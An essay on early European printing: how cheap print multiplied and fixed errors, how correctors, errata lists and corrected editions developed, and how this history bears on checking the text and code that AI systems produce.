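# What early printing shows about checking that lags behind cheap production, and what it implies for AI

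## Cheap printed books and the three kinds of checking

Printing with movable metal type began in Europe around 1450 in the German city of Mainz, where the goldsmith Johannes Gutenberg built the first press of this kind. By 1500 printers were at work in more than 200 European towns, and books cost about a third as much as before. A scribe who miscopied a word spoiled one book, but a printer who set the wrong word put it into every copy he sold. Printers, scholars, churches and governments responded with several kinds of checking, including proofreading, licensing by censors and peer review, in which specialists assess a scholarly work before publication. Some of these checks began almost as soon as printing did, while peer review took centuries to develop.

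Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar problem, because AI systems produce text and computer code at very little cost and often faster than people can check them. Verification, or checking, means any procedure that establishes whether a text, program or claim is what it should be.

### How scribes and printers made a book

Before Gutenberg, scribes made most European books by copying existing ones out by hand. Our World in Data gives the economic historian Gregory Clark's figure of about 3,000 words of plain text a day. At that pace, one person needed many months to copy a Bible, and a second copy took as long as the first.

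A printer did much of the labour before any copy existed. Workers first cast large numbers of single metal letters in a small hand-held mould, which was probably Gutenberg's most important invention. A compositor then set the type, picking out letters one by one to match the author's or editor's text and building them up into lines and pages. Pressmen inked the pages and pressed paper against them with a wooden screw press much like the ones farmers already used. After printing enough copies of a sheet, the workers usually took the type apart and reused the letters for later sheets. All the copies printed from one setting of type make up an edition. Many printing houses also had a corrector, who prepared the text for the compositor and read the proofs, the trial sheets printed before the main run.

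Because printers took the type apart after printing, they had to decide at the start how many copies to make. If a printer made 300 copies and then found buyers for 600, a compositor had to set the whole book again.

### Output and prices after 1450

The standard figures for book output come from Buringh and Van Zanden (2009). *Charting the “Rise of the West”* estimates the production of manuscripts and printed books in Western Europe over thirteen centuries and finds average growth of around one percent a year. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, the manuscript estimates come from a sample of known manuscripts, corrected for the places and periods it under-represents. For printed books, Buringh and Van Zanden counted editions in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed average print run, which rose from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 in 1500. On these estimates,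 Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. AI Impacts calculates that the doubling time of output fell from 104 years to 43 once printing arrived, though it considers the manuscript data very shaky because they were corrected so heavily.

The estimate for printed books is more likely to be too low than too high. Buringh and Van Zanden made no allowance for lost editions that left no trace, and the print runs they assumed look low. Leu (2017), in *Book Printing in Europe*, puts the average edition at over 1,000 copies around 1500, twice their figure. He also counts roughly 27,000 surviving editions from before 1501. Even at 300 to 500 copies each, that makes about 8 to 13 million books in half a century. Scribes in the German Empire had been producing 15,000 to 20,000 manuscripts a year, and according to Leu,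 print overtook them there in 1469.

Prices are harder to establish because few early ones survive. Clark found only 32 English price quotations from before 1450, for manuscripts of very different size and quality. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, finds that the price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Much of that fall fits into a shorter period. Van Zanden (2005), in *De timmerman, de boekdrukker en het ontstaan van de Europese kenniseconomie*, modelled Dutch book prices from wages and the cost of paper, and the modelled prices fall by 50 to 60 percent between 1475 and 1495. Recorded prices fell by as much as 70 percent.

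Individual purchases show the same trend. Dondi (2020), in *From the Corpus Iuris to ‘psalterioli da puti’, on Parchment, Bound, Gilt*, compared prices that early owners wrote inside their books with those in the ledger of a Venetian bookseller, Francesco de Madiis. A buyer in Rome paid four florins, worth several hundred soldi, for a printed copy of Cicero's letters in 1468. By the mid-1480s, de Madiis was selling a newer edition for 40 soldi. Some of her other comparisons show larger price differences but are less fair, because they compare books on parchment with books on paper.

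Accounts differ on how cheap the first printed books were. Dondi and Leu both find that in the 1460s a printed book cost about as much as a manuscript. But History of Information's *Printing Decreased the Costs of Books by 80%* records a boast in a Roman edition of 1468 that prices had already fallen by 80 percent, and van Zanden cites a modern estimate that printed texts in 1470 were 50 to 80 percent cheaper than handwritten ones. The boast came from a printing house with books to sell, so the purchase notes deserve more weight, though they are few and several concern luxury copies.

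For a later draft, *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (2019), Dittmar gathered prices from over 1,600 sales between 1460 and 1625. In the 1460s, 200 printed pages cost close to 100 days of an unskilled worker's wages. By 1600 they cost less than one day's. The average decline is 2.4 percent a year, or about 1.8 percent after adjusting for changes in format, illustration and subject. Over fifty years, those rates compound to falls of about 70 and 60 percent, close to the two-thirds figure.

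The labour of making a copy fell much further than the price did. According to Our World in Data, a scribe's fee for copying a translation of Plato was about 340 times what the Ripoli press in Florence charged per copy to print it in 1483. Book prices fell less in large part because of paper, which by van Zanden's account made up about half the cost of producing a book, and a press used as much of it per copy as a scribe did. Competition then lowered prices over a long period. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, writing for LSE, estimate that one additional printing firm in a city cut book prices there by 25 percent.

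Whether a book was cheap also depended on the kind of book and the buyer. Leu stresses that a journeyman earned about one guilder a month when an unbound missal cost two to four, and he thinks ordinary people could rarely afford print before the 1520s. Dondi disputes that print was a luxury trade. De Madiis sold around 25,000 books in less than four years from 1484, and some 1,160 of his 6,950 recorded sales came to ten soldi or less. Ten soldi was about a sixth of what a painter's assistant in Venice earned in a month. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since a workman could afford a child's psalter or a school grammar but not a large folio.

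### Why the trade took decades to pay

Gutenberg went bankrupt because he could mass-produce books at a time when there was no way to distribute them, according to Ada Palmer, a Renaissance historian at the University of Chicago, in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*. In her telling, he printed 300 Bibles, found seven buyers in a small inland town, and was left with 293 copies. She says the bank that seized his press also failed, as did his apprentices, who fled their debts and ended up in Venice.

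Upfront costs made this worse. A printer paid for paper, type and wages months before he sold anything, and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, singles out paper as the expense that made each edition a large bet. Hellinga's *Financing, print-runs and prices* describes how printers covered these costs by forming temporary partnerships, sometimes to finance a single book, or by finding a patron who paid for the whole edition.

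Venice solved the selling problem because ships from all over the Mediterranean called there. A printer could hand ten Bibles to each of thirty captains bound for thirty different cities. Book fairs such as Frankfurt's later did the same job on land. A printer arrived with a thousand copies of one title, swapped them with other printers, and went home with five copies each of two hundred titles to sell in his own town. Palmer puts the start of steady profits in the 1490s, forty years after the invention. Pamphlets, which were quicker to print and move, became an important trade only in the 1510s.

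Palmer's outline is sound, but some of the details are uncertain. Hellinga gives about 175 copies for the Gutenberg Bible, so Palmer's figures of 300 and seven are best read as an illustration. Her account of the financier's fate is more doubtful. Johann Fust, who lent Gutenberg the money and then took him to court, was printing in Mainz with Peter Schoeffer in 1459, and Dondi found that a Venetian monastery bought one of their books two years later for 18 ducats. So a Mainz printer could reach a distant buyer early on, at least with a very expensive volume and a rich customer. Some firms also prospered before the 1490s. De Madiis's shop was busy by 1484, and Anton Koberger of Nuremberg, who started shortly after 1470, owned the largest printing firm in Germany by 1489. Still, Dondi agrees with Palmer on the main point. Historians usually call the trouble that printers ran into in 1472 a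 crisis of overproduction, but Dondi describes it as a phase in which mass production had no trade network to support it.

Even with a network, books were hard to ship because they were heavy and damp ruined them. Dittmar's 2011 paper cites contracts in which a journey of about 360 kilometres added 20 percent to the price. Reprinting a book was often cheaper than shipping it, so when readers in Strasbourg wanted a work from Wittenberg, a Strasbourg printer commonly set the type again. A popular text therefore spread through many editions from many shops, and each time the type was set, printers could introduce new mistakes and had a new chance to check the text.

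### Fidelity, accuracy and permission

"Checking" a book can mean three different things. When printing began, European doctors still treated the anatomical works of Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, as authoritative. A corrector reading a proof of Galen made a fidelity check, in which he compared the proof with the text it was meant to reproduce and marked the compositor's errors. Even a perfect fidelity check left Galen's own errors in place. Finding those took an accuracy check, which tests whether what a text says is true. Andreas Vesalius made one in 1543, when he published a book on anatomy that listed errors in Galen. A censor reading Galen made a permission check, in which he decided whether an authority, such as the Church or the city, allowed the book to be published. He could approve it even if its anatomy was wrong.

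The same three kinds of checking are separate when a company asks an AI system to rewrite an old payroll program in a newer programming language. Engineers can run both versions on identical inputs and compare the results, which is a fidelity check. If the old program used an out-of-date tax rate, the new one could match it to the cent and still be wrong. Only an accuracy check, which compares the output with current law, will catch that error. A manager or regulator may also have to approve the new program before anyone uses it. This is a permission check, and the person who gives approval may never have looked at the code.

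These checks call for different people. A corrector needed the original, good eyesight and knowledge of the text's language. Vesalius needed bodies to dissect and years of training, and a censor needed an office with the power to refuse. There was little reason to expect all the checks to appear at the same time. The books that printers chose at first also favoured checking for fidelity. Leu finds that the great majority of the authors printed most often in the fifteenth century had lived before printing was invented, and that thirty-eight authors or texts account for nearly 8,000 of the 27,000 early editions. For an old text with a settled reputation, the obvious worry was whether the new copy matched the old one.

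### The claim about printing and AI

The claim under test is that printing multiplied errors, correction came only decades later, and AI may repeat the pattern unless people first build institutions for checking.

Each part of the claim needs to be more precise before evidence can test it. "Multiplied errors" compares printers with scribes, who also made many errors, and van Zanden counts it among the great benefits of printing that proof correction let printers produce identical and more or less correct copies. "Correction" could mean any of the three checks. "Decades later" depends on the starting date. A practice that became common in the 1480s came thirty years after Gutenberg's invention, about ten years after prices began to fall steeply, and, by Palmer's dating, before most printers were making money. The part about AI is a forecast, and it also assumes that whatever delayed the checking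 of books will delay the checking of what AI systems produce.

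## How printing multiplied errors

The accuracy of the identical copies that van Zanden praises depended on the checking done before the press ran. A missed mistake went into the whole edition, and often into the next edition too.

### From the author's handwriting to the reprint

Many mistakes began in authors' manuscripts. Smyth, in *Queer Failure and Early Modern Books* (2025), studied the notes in which English printers and authors apologised for the faults in their books. About 471 books printed in England before 1640 have such a note in continuous prose. Printers complained of handwriting that was "very harde & small" and of manuscripts crowded with words between the lines. One author delivered his text and then sent a series of additions, which the printer struggled to put in the right places.

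The compositor set this manuscript in type, often in a hurry and sometimes in a language he did not know. Edmund Lechmere told his readers in 1629 that he had to use a printer who did not understand the language. A collection of Calvin's sayings went to press in 1596 straight from the first draft, and the whole job took at most six days. The Dresden printer Wolfgang Stöckel, quoted in a London Review of Books review of Anthony Grafton's *The Culture of Correction* (2011), blamed errors on winter evenings, when candlelight and warm rooms made the workers sleepy.

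A corrector might catch these slips if the shop employed one. In 1604, someone sent pages 371 to 578 of John Downame's book about Satan to a second printer to save time, but that printer had no corrector. Whoever wrote the apology for the book's serious faults traced them to that shop. Correctors also added mistakes of their own, and could repeat throughout a text an error that a tired compositor might make only once. The French printer Henri Estienne described one who changed every *proci* (suitors) to *porci* (pigs).

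A workman who noticed a fault during printing could stop the press and reset the type, but the sheets already printed kept the fault, so copies of the same edition could differ. Once the books had left the shop, the printer could do little. According to Gonville & Caius College's *Errata*, a binder or bookseller who spotted a problem quickly could warn the printer, but books often sold too fast for the printer to correct every copy. William Lambarde's *A Perambulation of Kent* (1576) contains a table of more than 100 corrections. The note above it is a request for the reader to correct his one copy by hand, since the printer would otherwise have to correct 600.

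Printers did not always correct errors in later editions, even when the errors had already been found and listed. The 1590 edition of Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene* included a list of "Faults escaped in the Print", but many of those faults were still there in the 1596 reprint.

Smyth warns against treating the apologies as plain records, because their writers were sometimes joking and followed the conventions of a genre. Authors also blamed printers, and printers blamed absent authors. The apologies are better evidence of what could go wrong with a book than of how often each problem occurred.

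### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a text has 100,000 words, that anyone who copies it gets one word in 1,000 wrong, and that people want 300 copies.

If 300 scribes independently copy a correct original and each makes about 100 slips, their copies contain about 30,000 wrong readings. A compositor with the same error rate also makes about 100 slips when he sets the text in type, and the press repeats them in all 300 printed copies, so the total is the same. A reader who owns a single copy is equally badly off in both cases.

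A reader can correct most scribal errors by comparing copies. Suppose he lays three manuscripts side by side and, at each word, accepts the reading that at least two of them share. This can fail only where two or more scribes slipped on the same word. If each scribe independently has a chance *p* of slipping at any one word, the chance of that is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 3*p*². With *p* at one in 1,000, that is about three in a million. Over 100,000 words, the reader should expect about 0.3 such places, compared with 100 errors in a single manuscript. Even there he will usually notice a problem, because two scribes who miscopy the same word seldom write the same wrong word.

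Three printed copies have the same 100 wrong words in the same places. A reader who compares them finds no disagreement and so corrects nothing, and comparing all 300 copies would not help. These are shared errors, mistakes that appear in every copy or every checker, so comparing them does not reveal the mistakes. Several AI systems that check one another's work can share errors too.

| | 300 independent manuscripts | 300 printed copies |
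|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings in all copies together | about 30,000 | about 30,000 |
| Places in the text that are wrong in at least one copy | about 26,000 | about 100 |
| Wrong places left after comparing three copies | about 0.3 | about 100 |
| Words someone must read to check every copy | 30 million | 100,000 |

The last row shows the advantage of printing. A corrector who finds one wrong word before the print run fixes it in all 300 copies. If he finds 90 of the 100 slips, he prevents 27,000 wrong readings by reading the text once. Doing the same for the manuscripts would mean reading 300 books. Printing therefore increased both the harm from missing a mistake and the benefit of catching one before the run. After the run, the printer had to correct copies one by one, and Lambarde's readers were asked to share that work.

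Real scribes were less independent than the ones in the example. They copied from one another, and Gonville & Caius College notes that some were told to reproduce any mistakes they found so that the copy would match its model exactly. If three manuscripts all descend from one faulty manuscript, comparing them removes each scribe's own slips but not the inherited ones. Mistakes also accumulated with each copying, so at the rate in the example, a manuscript ten copyings away from the original would have about 1,000 wrong words. Medieval readers therefore faced shared errors too, and the contrast between scribes and printers was smaller than the table suggests.

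Printers could also restore some independence between copies by setting the same work from different manuscripts. Their mistakes then differed, so a scholar could find errors by comparing the editions. But a printer who set his type from an earlier edition repeated its errors and added his own.

*Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, is more optimistic. According to the notes, scribes could introduce unnoticed mistakes with each new copy, whereas printers drew attention to mistakes by mass-producing them. This is partly right, because when hundreds of people own copies with the same error, any one of them can find it for all the others. But that person needs some way to recognise the error other than looking at another copy, and this was much easier for some books than for others.

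### Misprinted Bibles and faulty sea tables

The lecture notes use a famous misprint as their example. In 1631 Robert Barker, the King's printer, printed a King James Bible that left the "not" out of the seventh commandment, so that it read "Thou shalt commit adultery." According to the London Review of Books, Barker was fined £300 and most copies were soon burned. Gonville & Caius College adds that Charles I ordered the burning and that around 11 copies of this "Wicked Bible" survive. The Archbishop of Canterbury complained that compositors were now boys and that correctors were unlearned. According to Johns's *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books* (1998), the Archbishop also made Barker publish three texts in ancient Greek, which began a scheme that eventually grew into Oxford University Press.

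It is still unclear whether the missing word was an accident or sabotage. Other Bibles had similar errors. A Geneva Bible of 1562 has "Blessed are the place-makers", and the unrighteous inherit the Kingdom of God in a King James Bible of 1653.

These misprints became famous partly because they were easy to spot. Anyone who knew the Ten Commandments could check the printed text against memory, but a reader cannot spot a wrong figure in a table of numbers that way.

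Sailors depended on such tables. To find his latitude, a navigator measured the sun's height at noon and looked up its declination (its angle north or south of the celestial equator) for that date. In northern waters his latitude was usually 90 degrees, minus the sun's height, plus its declination. An error of one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) in the table put his calculated position off by one nautical mile.

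According to *The 'Regiments' of sun and pole star*, a study of declination tables in early modern England, the English knew almost nothing about celestial navigation when their country began to rise as a sea power. They hired Spanish and Portuguese navigators and translated their manuals, starting with Martín Cortés's in 1561. In 1599 the mathematician Edward Wright published *Certain Errors in Navigation*. In the Linguistic DNA text of the book, he reported that the declinations English seamen ordinarily used "notably err from the truth of the Heavens". Wright observed the sun himself, calculated new tables to agree with his observations, and used the tables for days when he had made no observation.

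A corrector could have checked one of the older manuals digit by digit against its Spanish original and found nothing wrong. A sailor who compared two manuals would have learned little if both took their figures from the same source. Both would have been checking fidelity, whereas Wright found the errors by checking accuracy. It is unclear from his complaint how many of the errors came from copying and how many from the astronomical data behind the tables. Either way, each printer who faithfully reproduced a bad table put it in front of more sailors.

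A table that was accurate when first printed could become inaccurate even if later printings copied it exactly. Wright's book reached a third impression in 1657, and its publisher, Joseph Moxon, admitted in the preface that the tables dated from 1608 (copy on Distant Reader). The English calendar year was then about 11 minutes too long, which adds up to roughly nine hours between those dates. Around the equinoxes the sun's declination changes by about one minute of arc an hour, so a sailor who used the 1608 figures uncorrected in 1657 could have been some nine nautical miles out, even if he chose the matching year in the leap-year cycle. The book included a method for updating the table, so he could avoid the error by following the instructions and doing the arithmetic.

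### Early warnings

Scholars noticed the danger within about 25 years of Gutenberg's invention. The Italian humanist Niccolò Perotti had praised the press for years, but around 1470 he read a printed edition of Pliny's *Natural History*, an ancient Roman encyclopaedia, and its errors infuriated him. He decided it would be better to do without printed books than to have them copied a thousand times and sent through every province. According to the blog post *exe libris 5* (2012), he asked the Pope to set up a board of learned correctors to examine every text before anyone printed it.

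Perotti thought he would be a suitable member of that board, and he was a quarrelsome critic who had also attacked another scholar's work on the poet Martial. The Pliny made him angry with its editor, Giovanni Andrea Bussi, as well as with the workmen. Bussi had to choose between readings in damaged manuscripts, and whatever he chose went into every copy.

The German astronomer Johannes Regiomontanus made the same point more calmly a few years later, writing that printing does people as much harm "if it multiplies erroneous works" as it does them good by spreading properly corrected ones. The University of Cambridge's *Regiomontanus and Books* describes how he moved to Nuremberg and set up his own press to reform astronomy. In 1474 he published a list of books he had printed or meant to print, including works by Ptolemy, Euclid and Archimedes. Critics thought the list disrespectful to the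 earlier translators whose work he proposed to replace. He answered them, and gave his warning about printing, in a pamphlet attacking a standard astronomy textbook, the *Theorica planetarum*. The Gesamtkatalog der Wiegendrucke, a catalogue of fifteenth-century printed books, dates the pamphlet to about 1475.

Regiomontanus was defending his own business, since he planned to sell corrected texts, but he also acted on the principle. His workshop corrected typographical errors by hand before the books went out, doing on a small scale the copy-by-copy work that Lambarde's printer later left to the reader. He died in 1476 with most of the programme unfinished.

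Later writers treated printing errors as ordinary. The Newberry Library's *Printer's Errors* discusses the prefaces to books by the Italian grammarian Antonio Mancinelli, in which editors and printers openly said that printing introduced errors and then perpetuated them. They had a motive to say so, because they were advertising corrected reprints, and faults in the old edition gave people a reason to buy the new one.

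### Eisenstein and Johns on whether print made texts reliable

Historians disagree about how much printing helped in the long run. The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case for the press in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Her central idea was fixity, meaning that printed copies of a text stayed the same. Handwritten texts changed each time someone copied them, and scholars spent much of their effort recovering what earlier scholars had already known. Printing a map or star chart produced hundreds of matching copies, so readers in different cities could discuss the same object, report its mistakes and build on it. Working Library's *Typographical disfixity* quotes her calling this fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning".

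Eisenstein's best evidence is how quickly several fields changed together. Before 1600, scholars had overhauled their methods for charting the planets, mapping the earth, aligning historical dates, codifying laws and compiling bibliographies. In each field they first reproduced the achievements of the ancient Greeks and then surpassed them in a remarkably short time. She argued that printers had already transformed what any reader could obtain during Copernicus's lifetime, from 1473 to 1543, in answer to the view that astronomers had no revolutionary new data until fifty years after his death.

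Lambarde's table of corrections also supports her. A list of 100 faults is useful to 600 readers only if their copies have the same faults in the same places, and no scribe could have written such a list for other people's manuscripts. When copies share an error, comparing them won't reveal it, but a single notice can correct them all.

In *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, the shorter version of her book, Eisenstein separates the claim that printing standardised texts from claims about how standard texts affected laws, languages and habits of thought. She considers the latter much harder to establish.

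The British historian Adrian Johns disputed the basis of the argument in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He held that the press did not make books trustworthy. A review in Times Higher Education, *Printing practice done by the book* (2000), summarises his view that authors and printers had to give print its authority and reliability over time, and that they often failed. In a short essay, Johns points out that early printers were craftsmen who felt no duty to follow an author's text letter by letter. Readers expected them to interpret it, so an author who cared about the result had to supervise the printing in person.

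Johns's strongest evidence is piracy. He writes that by about 1525 unauthorised printers were producing Martin Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of Luther's own printers. A buyer could not easily know whose text he had. The History News Network gives another of his examples, pirate editions of *Hamlet* in which "To be, or not to be" is followed by "Aye, there's the point." Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a page of reading notes on his book, quotes his conclusion that "whether printed professions could be trusted must always be contestable."

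In Johns's view, men of high standing went to great trouble over printing because they could not rely on the ordinary book trade to deliver a text as its author meant it. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe ran a press at his castle observatory and, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book*, delivered his observations to noblemen and universities himself. Isaac Newton and the astronomer John Flamsteed fought over the printing of Flamsteed's observations.

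The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass reports that most specialists think Johns has finally discredited Eisenstein. In his summary, Johns holds that printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardised than manuscripts. This goes too far on fixity. Copies of one edition differed at a few corrected places, whereas independent scribes in the worked example would disagree somewhere in about a quarter of the text. Lambarde's table would have been useless if printed copies had varied as manuscripts did.

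Johns is more convincing about reliability. A text can stay fixed and still be wrong, like the tables Wright's seamen used. A pirated text wasn't necessarily bad, since an unauthorised printer might copy it accurately, but the buyer couldn't tell. Corrections accumulated, as Eisenstein says, when an author or printer gathered them, put them into the next edition, and persuaded buyers to choose it over a rival's cheaper, uncorrected one.

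## Proofreaders, errata lists and corrected editions

In a large printing house, the corrector was responsible for finding mistakes. By the late sixteenth century his work followed a routine, which the Basel scholar Theodor Zwinger set out in two diagrams in a book of 1577. *Humanists with Inky Fingers* (Grafton, 2011), a lecture on Renaissance correctors, reprints both. Zwinger divided a printer's staff into mechanical workers, who set the type, inked it and printed the sheets, and theoretical workers, who were the correctors. In his diagrams, correctors only compare the printed text with the original. In practice they did much more, and the routine often broke down.

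### Preparing the manuscript

The corrector started work before the compositor set any type. Authors wrote illegibly and paid little attention to punctuation, so the corrector had to turn the manuscript into a text the compositor could follow. Jerome Hornschuch, who published the first manual for correctors in Leipzig in 1608, complained about authors' handwriting by asking whether hens have hands. He expected correctors to decipher it, correct the grammar and punctuation, and write the indexes, tables of contents and blurbs.

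Manuscripts that were hard to read cost extra money to print. *The Golden Compasses* (Voet, 1969), a history of Christopher Plantin's Antwerp printing firm, cites a bonus of three guilders that Plantin paid his compositors in 1564 for coping with words added to a manuscript. The Spanish chronicler Esteban de Garibay, who came to Antwerp to oversee the printing of his history of Spain, hired four copyists to rewrite the text in a French hand because he found that Flemish compositors read French handwriting more easily than Spanish. In 1587 Plantin urged a friar who was translating an atlas into Spanish to keep his *u* distinct from his *n*, his *e* from his *c* and his *t* from his *r*, especially in words the printers might not know. A compositor who does not know a word cannot use its meaning to choose between two letters, and a corrector who does not know it either will let the wrong choice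 through.

Correctors also changed what authors had written. In 1598 Balthasar Moretus, who later ran Plantin's firm, noticed a grammatical mistake in the Latin title of a forthcoming book. He told a friend that he did not like to raise it with the author, a gentleman who might think him disrespectful, but that the honour of both author and press was at stake. Someone corrected the title before the book appeared. Theodor Poelman, another Antwerp corrector, preferred to ask the author. According to O'Doherty's *Taking Pains*, he wrote to a poet that he had marked some passages he could not understand and would be grateful for an explanation.

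Mistakes were cheapest to fix before the sheets were printed. Peric (2024), reviewing the essay collection *Printing and Misprinting*, reports that Jan Moretus, Plantin's son-in-law and successor, relied first on a detailed check of the manuscript. He reprinted faulty sheets only as a second resort, because reprinting was expensive.

### Three readings of the proof

Once the compositor had set the pages for a sheet, the pressmen printed a proof. The corrector might then work with a lector, an assistant who read the manuscript aloud while the corrector followed the proof, as the London Review of Books describes. This let the corrector keep his eyes on the proof without losing his place. But he couldn't hear how the words were spelled, so he had to know the spelling himself.

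He marked faults in the margin with signs that became the trade's shorthand. The best known is the *deleatur* (Latin for "let it be deleted"), a looped letter that comes from the Greek delta. Hornschuch's manual included a table of these signs, and proofreaders still use some of them.

The correctors in Zwinger's second diagram read every leaf three times. They compared a proof with the original in the first two readings. In the third they compared a fresh proof with the second corrected proof, to see whether the compositor had made the changes they had marked.

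A made-up example shows why the third reading was useful. Suppose a compositor makes 100 slips, the corrector finds 80 percent of the faults at each full reading, and the compositor makes a new fault in one of every ten places he corrects. After the first reading, 20 slips remain and the compositor has added 8. The second reading finds about 22 of these 28, leaving 6, and the compositor adds 2 more while correcting the 22. The third reading is quick because it covers only those 22 places, and it can catch the 2 new faults. About 6 faults then go into every copy. A real shop would probably do worse, since a corrector who has overlooked a slip once is likely to overlook it again.

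Checking often continued after the run had begun. *correcting mistakes*, a post on the Folger Shakespeare Library's blog The Collation, compares two versions of the title page of an English petition to the House of Commons. In one, "about" twenty thousand people have signed and "Citizens" lacks its *t*. In the other, the *t* is there and the number is "above" twenty thousand. A commenter suggested that the printer may have stopped the press because more signatures had come in, and corrected the spelling at the same time.

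Since printers usually kept the sheets they had printed, a buyer could not tell which version of a page he would get. Readers learned from the errata list in Geoffrey Whitney's *Choice of Emblemes* (1586), shown on Early Printed Books' *errata list* page, that the printers had corrected most of the mistakes during printing but that many leaves still had them. To control such errors, Matthew Parker, Archbishop of Canterbury under Elizabeth I, had presses installed in his own residence to print his history of the English Church, according to Peric. His staff made a huge number of changes during the run and went on correcting after he died. The book was one of the most closely checked of its time, but so many changes during the run must have made its copies differ a good deal.

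### How early correction began

Printers could take up correction quickly because scholars already practised it. In fourteenth- and fifteenth-century Italy, an author who wrote in Latin published a work by preparing a master copy for the booksellers' scribes. Mistakes in it could humiliate him. The scholar Lorenzo Valla wrote a dialogue in which a cook and a stable-boy read out a text by his enemy Poggio Bracciolini and pick apart its Latin. Careful authors therefore showed their work to a critical friend first. Poggio sent his dialogues *On Avarice* to Niccolò Niccoli and waited two months for a reply. According to Grafton, Niccoli objected to both the style and the content. Poggio was hurt, but he made the changes before he let the work circulate.

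Some of these critics went on to work for printers. Around 1470 Giannantonio Campano was editing Livy and other ancient authors for Ulrich Han, one of the first printers in Rome. Pope Pius II had let him cut and correct his memoirs, and Campano inserted a poem of his own. According to his biographer, Campano was so well known in Rome that no scholar dared to publish without consulting him, and no printer in Italy wanted to publish a book without a prefatory letter by him. The biographer was writing to honour Campano, so some of this is flattery, but the career is well documented. Bussi, whose edition of Pliny so angered Perotti, worked in Rome in the same years. These men brought to printing a habit of reading carefully and rewriting other people's texts.

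Elsewhere the printers, many of them educated men, at first read their own proofs, according to *The Corrector of the Press in the Early Days of Printing* (McMurtrie, 1922). They soon had specialist correctors, or at least used a specialist's methods. A proof sheet survives from an edition of Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook of Roman law, which Peter Schoeffer's shop in Mainz printed in 1475. Its margins already contain the deletion mark in the form later correctors used.

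Regiomontanus had published his *Ephemerides*, nearly 900 pages of tables of the positions of the sun, moon and planets, the year before. The Gesamtkatalog der Wiegendrucke estimates the run at probably 1,000 copies and notes that in many of them someone in the workshop corrected the misprinted figures by hand. If the workshop did this for the whole run, it had to correct each misprint it noticed in up to 1,000 copies.

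All this work brought the printed tables closer to what Regiomontanus had calculated, but it could not correct errors in the calculations themselves. *A Simple Error Formula for the Lunar Ephemeris of Regiomontanus* (Brosche and Kokott, 1999) analyses his positions for the moon. He used the ancient astronomer Ptolemy's theory, which leaves out a regular change in the moon's speed now called the variation. As a result, his moon can be two-thirds of a degree out of place at the first and last quarters, which is more than the moon's width in the sky. This error shrinks to nothing at new and full moon, so an astronomer who tested the tables only against eclipses would not have noticed it. Other causes added a scatter of about half a degree.

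Some printers were still correcting by hand two decades later. According to Peric, the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius personally wrote corrections into hundreds of finished copies. Peric singles out a Greek collection that Aldus published in 1496. By then, about forty years after the first printed Bible, the better shops routinely checked for fidelity. Hornschuch's manual, which appeared more than a century later, described a long-established craft.

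### Low pay, haste and correctors' own mistakes

Proofreaders were few and poorly paid. According to Voet, Plantin paid his compositors and pressmen 4,141 guilders in 1566 and his proofreaders 294, less than 6 percent of the year's wages. This was partly because a shop needed fewer proofreaders, who read a text two or three times however many copies the pressmen printed. But each proofreader also earned little. The payrolls of the Basel firm of Froben and Episcopius list proofreaders before labourers, yet the best compositors and pressmen earned more.

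Plantin treated proofreading as a general expense. Between 1563 and 1567 he calculated what each book cost him to produce, in one of the earliest known examples of industrial costing. He included the paper, the compositors' and pressmen's wages, the illustrations, and the fees of authors and translators. He left out the proofreaders' wages, along with the ink, candles and charcoal for heating, and allowed for them later when he set the price. He could therefore look up what a particular book had cost to print but not what it had cost to check. Other publishers valued correction less than Plantin did. O'Doherty cites the Italian book historian Lodovica Braida, who found that many regarded correctors as less essential than compositors and pressmen. Some saw them as a cause of delay and avoidable expense.

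Correctors had to be learned, and many of them hoped for better work. A visitor to Johann Froben's shop in Basel in 1534 regretted seeing the scholar Sigismund Gelenius employed there and called him "worthy of far better things". Poelman also worked as a cloth finisher, apparently because correcting did not pay enough. Hornschuch admitted that he had become a corrector only to escape being a private tutor, and he thought that most of his colleagues would leave at once if they could. Some did leave, including Olivier a Fine, who corrected for the Plantin firm for thirteen years and then, in 1593, "became discontented and left without saying good-bye", according to a note in the ledger. But two of Plantin's other correctors, Franciscus Raphelengius and Cornelis Kiliaan, stayed for many years and were apparently content.

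Correctors' low standing made checking harder, because they had to overrule men who ranked above them, and authors resented it. Theodor Bibliander, a Zurich scholar, received the printed sheets of his book on chronology from Basel in 1558 and was furious about the corrector's spelling and capitalization. It was too late to change them. He began his errata list by explaining that authors and correctors often disagree on such things, then listed at length the more serious errors the corrector had missed.

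Many books also went to press in a hurry. Printers wanted new titles ready for the Frankfurt fair, and the strain could be severe. Just before the fair of 1536, Thomas Platter of Basel was correcting proofs when his partner, Balthasar Ruch, attacked him with a heavy pine board. In 1478 a printer in Florence rushed out a piece of Medici propaganda, Angelo Poliziano's account of that year's plot against the family. According to Diamanti (2023), in another review of *Printing and Misprinting*, the haste filled the first edition with errors, which the printer then had to correct.

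Correctors also introduced mistakes, sometimes because they thought too hard about the meaning. In a collection of Greek poems, one of Aldus's proofreaders changed "eyes" to "lips" in the line "Drink to me only with thine eyes". He could not have got this change from comparing the text with the manuscript, and anyone who later checked the book against the original would have seen the error at once.

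Other changes were deliberate. When Copernicus's book on the motion of the earth went to press in Nuremberg in 1543, he was ill and far away, so Georg Joachim Rheticus and Andreas Osiander prepared the text and read the proofs for him. They made many small improvements, including necessary changes to some of his numbers. Osiander also added an unsigned preface telling readers to treat the theory as a hypothesis and not as the truth, though Copernicus believed it was true. Rheticus threatened to assault Osiander and took him and the printer to court, without success. Grafton finds Osiander's act outrageous but thinks it probably saved the book from being suppressed. Readers could not tell that Copernicus had not written the preface until people who knew the story, including the astronomer Johannes Kepler, wrote it into their own copies.

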